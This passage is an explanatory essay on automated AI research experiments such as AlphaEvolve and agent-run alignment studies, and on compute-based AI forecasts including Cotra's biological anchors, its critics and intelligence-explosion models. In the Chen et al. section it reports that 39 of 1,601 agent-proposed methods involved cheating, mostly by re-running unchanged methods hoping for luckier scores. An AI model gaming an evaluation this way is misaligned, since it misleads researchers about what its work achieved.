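The instruction set could not express convolution, the design for image recognition that Brooks credited to human ingenuity, so this search could not have found it with any amount of computing power. If a core performs about 10^10 FLOP/s, one experiment took roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about the same as Barnett's total for the experiments that introduced the transformer. The comparison is rough, and his total leaves out failed attempts, but people who started from decades of accumulated knowledge got a far more valuable idea from a similar amount of computation.

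### A learning rule that beat the hand-designed ones

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower search, for the rule a reinforcement-learning program uses to change its behaviour and predictions after each experience. Researchers had always written the most successful rules by hand. The DeepMind team made the rule a neural network. A population of agents used it to learn many different games, and the system adjusted the rule so that agents learning by it would collect more reward.

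Scoring a rule this way takes a lot of computation, because agents have to play for a long time before anyone can tell how well they learn. But the system calculates which small changes to the rule would help, so it needs far fewer attempts than a search that makes changes at random.

The discovered rule outperformed every existing rule on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Notes on the paper (2026) give the rule's score as 13.86, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human player. The rule also worked on games outside that set, including NetHack, and a version developed on a wider range of games was stronger. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had earlier described a rule derived from toy problems, which played Atari games with some success but didn't set records.

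This is good evidence that computing power can replace human design of one component. The researchers still supplied the surrounding framework, in which a neural network learns from rewards, and the games scored play automatically. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may in future lead the design of such algorithms, since they can use more data and compute.

### Language models that propose changes to programs

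AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, replaces random alterations with suggestions from a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A user writes a first program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks one earlier version to improve and several others as inspiration.
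3. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background material from the user.
4. A language model proposes specific edits to the code.
5. The system applies the edits and scores the result, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail early.
6. It stores the new version with its score and goes back to step 2.

In the paper's illustration, a language model is used to improve an image classifier. It suggests adding layers and switching to the training method AdamW, which it describes as usually better than the current one. The model had presumably learned about AdamW from human writing, whereas a random search would have to find it by chance.

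Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems that ask for an object with the best possible properties, such as the densest arrangement of spheres around another sphere. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. At Google, it improved job scheduling in data centres and sped up training of the language models that it uses itself. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system, Google DeepMind says it has deployed the resulting algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. The claims about Google's own systems are self-reported.

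The method does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People also put a lot of knowledge into the scoring function. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. A carelessly written scoring function can give a high score to a program that doesn't solve the intended problem, so users often had to run the search to find out what they had forgotten to specify.

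### AI agents on well-defined research tasks

By 2026, companies were giving AI agents whole research tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing a fixed set of checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

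These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. They don't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Code that already uses its chips almost fully can't be sped up much this way.

Anthropic also gave agents the problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance (0%) and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

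*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger test, also run partly at Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed had to train a model within about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, without copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

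On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 on that benchmark. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

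The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, 39 involved cheating, mostly by agents that re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score.

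### AI agents on open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems that no program could score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's new data differ from the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

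The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signals existed.

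The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped. AI reviewers repeatedly told them their papers were not good enough, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

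Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so their result may not hold for long.

Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more favourable but harder to interpret. The company asked models for the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another model, given the outcome of the work, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

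### What the laboratories measure about themselves

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

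Faster individual work need not speed up the whole laboratory by the same factor. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the work 50 times faster, the whole goes only 1.96 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In September 2026 it reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller gain is still possible, but the report shows that the amount of code written, or the speed-up on one task, is a poor measure of the pace of research.

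### Computing power or learned knowledge

The number of candidates varies enormously between these experiments. FunSearch, in the table below, was AlphaEvolve's predecessor from 2023.

| Search | Candidates tried | Cost of scoring one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Around 10^13 | Less than a millisecond on one core |
| FunSearch | Millions | Up to 20 minutes on one processor |
| Novikov and colleagues | Thousands | Up to about 100 hours of computing |
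| Chen and colleagues | About 150 per problem | About 30 minutes of training on one chip |
| Kirgis and colleagues | One paper per question | Days of work by experts |

The problems in the table differ too much to show how much compute can substitute for a given amount of knowledge. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve come closest to a fair comparison, since both used language models to improve programs, often for similar mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve needed a thousandth as many candidates, which is equivalent to about ten bits of knowledge by the rule for Levin's search. Some of this reduction comes from richer prompts, but AlphaEvolve also works better with stronger language models, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

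Language models acquire this knowledge by training on human writing, and that training takes a great deal of compute. The compute counted for each search excludes it, just as the chess comparisons excluded the training of Stockfish's neural network. Computing power has therefore replaced some human effort in these searches, but largely by making existing human ideas easier to apply.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents chose support this reading. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' proposals built on one published approach, and for power-seeking, 95% used a standard family of methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of the literature from one experiment, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%, though each version ran only once. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference, perhaps because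 they had already read much of what the researchers knew.

Agents can move away from familiar ideas when a search rewards them for it. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. Both winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the winner of the ordinary search. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, one did much better than that earlier winner and the other did worse.

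### Why a cheap and clear score matters so much

Most proposals fail, whether they come from random changes or a language model, so a search must be able to test many of them. The score must reflect small improvements, because the search builds later candidates on earlier ones. It must also be lower for mistaken proposals, since language models often propose things that sound right but are wrong. Games, mathematical constructions and the speed of code meet all three conditions. For a new research direction, the only trustworthy score may be the opinion of an expert who has spent months on the question.

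AI reviewers might eventually provide a cheaper way to score papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts considered serious. But both papers were bad, so the experiments could not test whether these reviewers would recognise a good one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and agents can miss the same systematic errors on tasks without clear criteria. A search that relied on such reviewers could produce papers that were convincing but wrong.

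Anthropic argues that this may not hold AI back much, because fundamental ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that work. But if Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is even roughly right, the switch to transformers was the largest source of past gains in training efficiency, and automating routine work would not cover such steps. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall until someone finds a successor to the transformer.

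The computing power needed for scoring would not by itself have prevented an automated search from finding the transformer. All the experiments in the original paper would take about 11 hours on one H100 at full speed, or a few times longer in practice, which is within the 100 hours that AlphaEvolve can use to evaluate a single candidate. It is much less certain that a language model would have proposed the design. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2017 and a score based on the translation tasks researchers used at the time.

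## The 2020 biological-anchors forecast, its critics and what happened

Cotra combined six estimates, including the evolution and lifetime anchors, into a forecast of when somebody could first afford to train a transformative model. Her 2020 report put the median at about 2050. It also specified how fast and how far algorithms would improve, so later measurements can be used to check how well a compute-based forecast accounted for progress in ideas.

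### How the model produces a date

For each year, the forecast compares the compute required to train a transformative model with the compute a developer can afford. The requirement starts at the amount needed with 2020 methods and falls as algorithms improve, while the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Training becomes possible once a developer can afford the required compute. Cotra was very unsure of the starting requirement, so she gave it a probability distribution, and the forecast therefore gives a probability for each year.

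The lifetime and evolution anchors count the operations directly. For the other four, Cotra used a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Her median was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.
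- K × P^α is the number of such rounds that training needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns by running research projects might wait months. Cotra called this delay, the horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She split the main estimate into short, medium and long horizons. In the middle of the medium range, each round of feedback takes about 30,000 subjective seconds, or eight hours. With 10^14 rounds, training takes 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 60 million times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025.

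The genome anchor uses the same formula but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra's assumptions for all six were:

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 times |
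| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 times |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

In the other half of the model, as Epoch AI summarises it, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining the two halves gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision.

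### The input Cotra had studied least

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her model's other three main components. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She started from the AlexNet study, which found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, and from Christiano's reading of Grace's survey, which gave doubling times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the doubling time to between 2 and 3.5 years, or progress of about 20% to 40% a year.

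She gave three reasons for expecting slower progress. The studies covered narrow tasks with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. No transformative model exists, so nobody can work directly on reducing the compute it needs, and any savings have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and the control of movement. She expected many readers to choose a different figure.

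Cotra distinguished this steady progress from breakthroughs, which would reduce the difficulty of training from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The halving times cover only steady progress. The forecast comes closest to including breakthroughs in its 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough, a case in which a breakthrough would be needed. Her definition leaves out new ideas that make an already feasible project need thousands of times less compute.

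### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no such graph for knowledge and almost no information about how knowledge changes the amount of computing power needed. They therefore can't get a date from computing power alone, however carefully they estimate it.

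He compared the method to a forecast based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thought AI systems and brains would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

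Yudkowsky took an example of such a change from the history of AI. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain, at 10 trillion operations per second, by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. The machines arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. When Moravec made his prediction, people mostly wrote AI programs and then ran them, so he had no reason to allow for an enormous training run. Even in 2007, the leading entry in a well-known contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 different models, and its designers had no standard way to turn much more compute into a much better single model. Deep learning then changed what researchers spent compute on. Yudkowsky expected more such changes over thirty years. He thought a halving time could not represent them, because he expected the people who build advanced AI to take a different route from Cotra's rather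 than follow hers with less compute.

He also applied the assumed rate to past systems. If algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, methods from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's. Later evidence supports his objection that these figures are too low. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM would need more than 500 times the compute of a transformer trained with 10^21 FLOP, which is roughly GPT-2's scale. That is a long extrapolation, but even the much lower estimate from released models, a factor of about 7, is well above 2. For Go, Hernandez and Brown guessed a factor of 1,000 or more.

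His title calls biological estimates "The Trick That Never Works", and he cites a rule attributed to Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits the rule exactly. The full record is more mixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Moravec revised his date to 2040 in 1999, and that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, forecasts that haven't failed yet.

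### Why the objection doesn't mean later AI

Yudkowsky expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, whereas critics who say that ideas are missing usually expect it to take longer. He thought any estimate based on today's methods was too high because knowledge almost never decreases, and he argued that researchers would look for methods that needed less computing power rather than wait thirty years to use one that needed more. He guessed, adding three question marks, that if AI came from methods as inefficient as present ones, it would probably come before 2040, because by any later date researchers would have found something better.

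Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* points out that this case is harder to make than the historical one. Moravec predicted AI too early, so his failure gives no reason to think that a 2050 forecast is too late.

Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to his own view in the dialogue. If known methods would work with the compute that Cotra estimated, her date is a rough upper limit, and new ideas can only make AI arrive sooner. If known methods might never work, her estimate could be too low, and nobody can call it predictably too high. He accepted that there was "some justice" in this. He said that biological estimates give very little information about the date, and that, as a separate matter, his own model happened to give an earlier one.

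He did doubt that known methods would work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's size, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since become much more capable than GPT-4, but developers also changed the data, the architecture and the later stages of training. Nobody has tested the unchanged design at that size, though scaling laws have continued to fit, which is evidence against his suspicion.

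He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a small change that could upset Cotra's calculation, but doubted that they would lead anywhere. Tian and colleagues later found that one such design reduced the compute needed sevenfold, a saving that would take 5.6 years at Cotra's rate of one halving every two years. Developers could have achieved the same result with more compute, however, so this shows that her rate was too slow, but it doesn't show that her method was wrong.

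### A soft upper bound or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report as an estimate of when developers could afford a deliberately crude approach to building AI, which was to train one enormous model with 2020 methods. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. The report did not claim that developers would build AI this way. Karnofsky argued that because the approach is unusually wasteful, the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when AI will arrive by any route. He made the same point in another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

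*Forecasting transformative AI* also addresses the argument that advanced AI needs fundamentally new ideas. Karnofsky accepted that it might, but argued that this would make Cotra's dates too early only if researchers could not find those ideas in several decades, even with plentiful money, talent and computing power. If a particular weakness held AI back, he expected many people to try to fix it. He thought the report's dates were more likely to be too late, because somebody might find a far more efficient way to train AI or combine several specialised systems.

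This is a good reply to the claim that missing ideas make the forecast worthless. But it depends on the crude method working, because a method that never succeeds sets no limit, even a soft one. Karnofsky acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that developers need more than money for chips and might find no way to give a model enough attempts at tasks such as scientific research.

The larger problem is that the people who defended the forecast as an upper bound also used it as their best guess. Karnofsky wrote that his dates were similar to Cotra's. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model had given her about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and that these were close to her overall views at the time. The argument from a crude method does not support a median of 2050 with an 8% chance by 2030, because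 those figures imply that AI by 2030 is unlikely, while an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with AI in 2030.

### How much depends on a few inputs

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* mainly objected that most of the attention went to the estimates of how much compute advanced AI requires, even though the model needs growth rates to turn those estimates into dates. Cotra's estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Her forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending determined when each amount would be affordable, and she had called these forecasts "much more tentative and unstable".

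The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, in passages that Alexander quotes, that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, because if chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even re-running evolution becomes affordable. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for being open about how little time she had spent on that forecast, but thought she had focused on the wrong things.

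Her own alternative settings show how much the choices matter. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists them:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with forecasts from a tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Their median forecast was that better algorithms would halve the required compute every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed for any anchor. But they expected chip prices to fall more slowly and spending to rise more slowly than she did, so the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 was only 20%, less than half of hers. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared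 with about 35% from the model with their inputs.

Cotra had used a distribution for the compute required but single values for halving times. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggested using distributions for such inputs too. Alexander thinks a formal analysis with uncertain halving times might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input and assigned more probability to early dates.

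### What happened to the inputs

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model, in which AI can speed up its own development. He compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements since then. According to Alexander's account of the comparison, Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and chip prices but ignored the growing length of training runs. They assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200%, or threefold. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and effective compute by a factor of 10.7.

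These measured figures are consistent, because 3.6 × 3.0 is 10.8, but the forecast figures are less so. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, which is also his figure for physical compute alone. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute grows only 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. Cheaper chips multiply affordable compute by 1.32 a year and larger budgets multiply it by 1.41, for a combined 1.87, and better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. A rate of 3.6 could at most describe the faster growth that she expected before 2025.

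Small differences in the yearly rate matter because the distance is so large. Alexander puts it at about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years is 12 × ln 10 / ln r, where r is the yearly factor:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 2.6 times | 28 to 32 | 2048–2052 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

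When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

Alexander attributes the low estimate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so little room for improvement remained, while progress on harder tasks was faster. The AlexNet study itself included evidence of this, since its figures for translation implied almost fourfold progress a year. Cotra's decision to round the rate down contributed less to the low estimate. Without it, a halving every 16 months would have given progress of 68% a year, still far below 200%.

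He also writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if the correction also removes Cotra's limits on the total reduction in required compute. The simplified calculation below shows why for the medium-horizon anchor, assuming that a developer could afford 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and that the requirement starts falling in 2020.

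| Assumptions | Year when training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2 years, up to a 1,000-fold saving | 2043 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, up to a 1,000-fold saving | 2043 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, with no limit | 2032 |
| The same, with physical compute growing 3.6 times a year | 2030 |

If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third each year, they reach Cotra's limit of a 1,000-fold saving by 2026, and developers then have to wait for cheaper chips and larger budgets. At her slower rate, they reach the limit around 2040, which is still before the training run becomes affordable, so the forecast date is the same. Her limit on what ideas could save over the whole century mattered as much as her estimate of how quickly they would arrive.

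Alexander also argues that Cotra's short horizon was too short, because AI systems already do tasks that take people seconds or hours, and that few human projects need a horizon of years. However, the horizon in Cotra's formula measures how long training has to wait for feedback, not how long a task takes. Developers have trained models largely to predict the next token, with feedback after every token, and these models can complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks better than Cotra's weights implied, as some reviewers of her report had expected.

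Measurements can show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but not yet that her date was wrong. Alexander calls a median in the 2050s implausible based on other forecasts, since most people in the debate now expect AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Alexander judged that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky described had not occurred by 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and researchers could express improvements as multiples of compute. He found only one break in the trend since the forecast, around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. He considered it interesting but too small to overturn the forecast's model.

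Reasoning models have some features of a new idea. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models then do better when they use more compute on each answer. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it leaves out this second use of compute. No one could have predicted the change from her 2020 inputs.

Reasoning models also depend heavily on scale, and they reuse older ideas. The underlying network is still a transformer, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some mathematics and science tests by as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have. At Cotra's rate of 30% a year, a tenfold gain would take almost nine years, while at threefold a year it would take about two. A tenfold gain covers only one of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude.

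By that estimate, reasoning models were a new idea, but developers could have matched their results on those tests by using about ten times as much training compute. The idea is therefore not what critics of compute-based forecasts mean by a conceptual insight. The estimate might be too low for later models, since reinforcement learning may help more as models get larger. It also leaves out the extra cost of each answer and tasks without checkable answers, where the gain could be much smaller.

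Alexander's broader verdict rests on weaker evidence. Researchers can express any improvement as a multiple of compute if the old method works at all, so the success of that measure doesn't rule out an unusual idea. The switch to transformers looks like a multiple of compute too. Six years is also a short time to test a prediction about three decades. Yudkowsky had allowed that AI might arrive by 2025 with methods much like those of 2021, and he expected new paradigms mainly if it did not. Alexander gives him credit for reasoning that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody replaced it. So far the evidence favours deep learning.

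### How certain the corrected rate is

The standard correction to Cotra's forecast now uses 200% a year, but other estimates range from 1.57-fold a year, in the small-scale tests of public recipes and data sets, to Ho's best guess of tenfold. If physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in 8 years at the highest of these rates and in 16 at the lowest. Even the 16-year figure is too optimistic, because nobody could afford to keep physical compute growing that fast for that long.

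Cotra was estimating progress towards a model that could transform the economy, which she expected to be slower than progress on tasks with clear scores. The later measurements also cover tasks with clear scores, so they don't address her reasons for caution. They show that she was wrong about the speed of progress on benchmarks and text prediction, which is strong but indirect evidence about the progress she was estimating.

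Algorithmic progress may also slow if compute grows more slowly, because scale-dependent innovations need ever-larger training runs and experiments need chips. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander lists a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 among the reasons AI might arrive later than he expects.

The effect on a forecast could be large. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, the medium-horizon compute requirement in 2025 was still about 250,000 times what a developer could afford. If growth in physical compute then slows to 1.5 times a year while algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 4.5 times a year and closes that gap in about 8 years. If algorithmic improvement also slows to 1.5 times a year, closing the gap takes about 15 years, and the forecast date moves from 2033 to 2040.

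## Forecasting models in which research produces the algorithms

Cotra's forecast used fixed rates of algorithmic progress that she chose in advance. Some recent work does the same. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), for example, multiplies effective compute by the same factor every year to account for better algorithms and data. A fixed factor predicts the same progress whether companies triple their research staff, run short of chips or hand the research to AI systems. Other forecasters have therefore built models that calculate the rate of progress from the amount of research.

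### The law of motion

Most of these models use an equation from a 1995 theory of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research input, which can be researchers, experiment compute, money or a mixture. The other three symbols are constants:

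- δ sets how productive research is overall.
- λ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how well parallel research adds up. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β unless research input rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × R^λ × A^(−β). This stays constant only if research input grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, in which case:

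growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that research input and efficiency have both been tripling every year. If research input stops growing, efficiency keeps rising by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. After five years it is about 6.5 times its starting level, instead of 243 times. Anyone who extends a past rate of algorithmic progress is therefore assuming that research input will keep growing.

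If AI systems do the research, better algorithms also increase R. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this case by holding compute constant and making cognitive labour proportional to the level of software. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises over time. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while compute and human labour stay fixed. When λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

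Published estimates of this ratio fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

### Automated tasks and the wider economy

Tom Davidson (2023) added this feedback to Cotra's approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated how much more effective compute the full set of tasks would need and how quickly effective compute would grow. In his model, as AI systems take over more of the tasks in hardware and software research, research input rises and the remaining gap closes faster.

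Davidson's answer was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. A transition that short doesn't require much feedback. Epoch AI has since measured effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, a rate that would close a 10,000-fold gap in 3.9 years with no help from AI. Davidson assumed much slower algorithmic progress, so his forecast relied more on feedback and spending.

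*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that he also based his estimate of the compute needed for full automation on the same biological reasoning as Cotra. His model improves the account of how developers reach that amount, but it cannot correct an error in the estimate.

*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model, adds the rest of the economy. AI automates work, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research. Software efficiency, S, follows the law of motion with research spending, I, as the input:

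growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ and φ correspond to δ and β. Hardware has its own equation of the same form. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. Both kinds of progress have upper limits. In the model, inference compute can also replace some training compute. In one example, an AI system trained with 10^30 effective FLOP can use up to 100 times more computation on difficult tasks, which allows it to do tasks that would otherwise require a training run of 10^31.

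GATE's users choose the assumptions and get simulated paths for automation, investment and economic growth. The model uses total spending as its research input and doesn't track experiment compute and AI labour separately, so it can't simulate a shortage of one while the other is plentiful. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data, and that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, without accounting for differences between small and large training runs. The training experiments suggest that data and scale account for much of past progress, so these are serious omissions in a forecast of algorithms.

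### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the work inside an AI company in more detail. In its December 2025 model, research effort equals the number of experiments the company can run multiplied by its research taste, or skill at choosing them. Research effort raises software efficiency through the law of motion.

AI systems first take over coding, which lets the company run more experiments. Their research taste also improves as effective compute grows, and they replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. The company's average taste rises slowly while the AI systems replace the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the systems' judgement.

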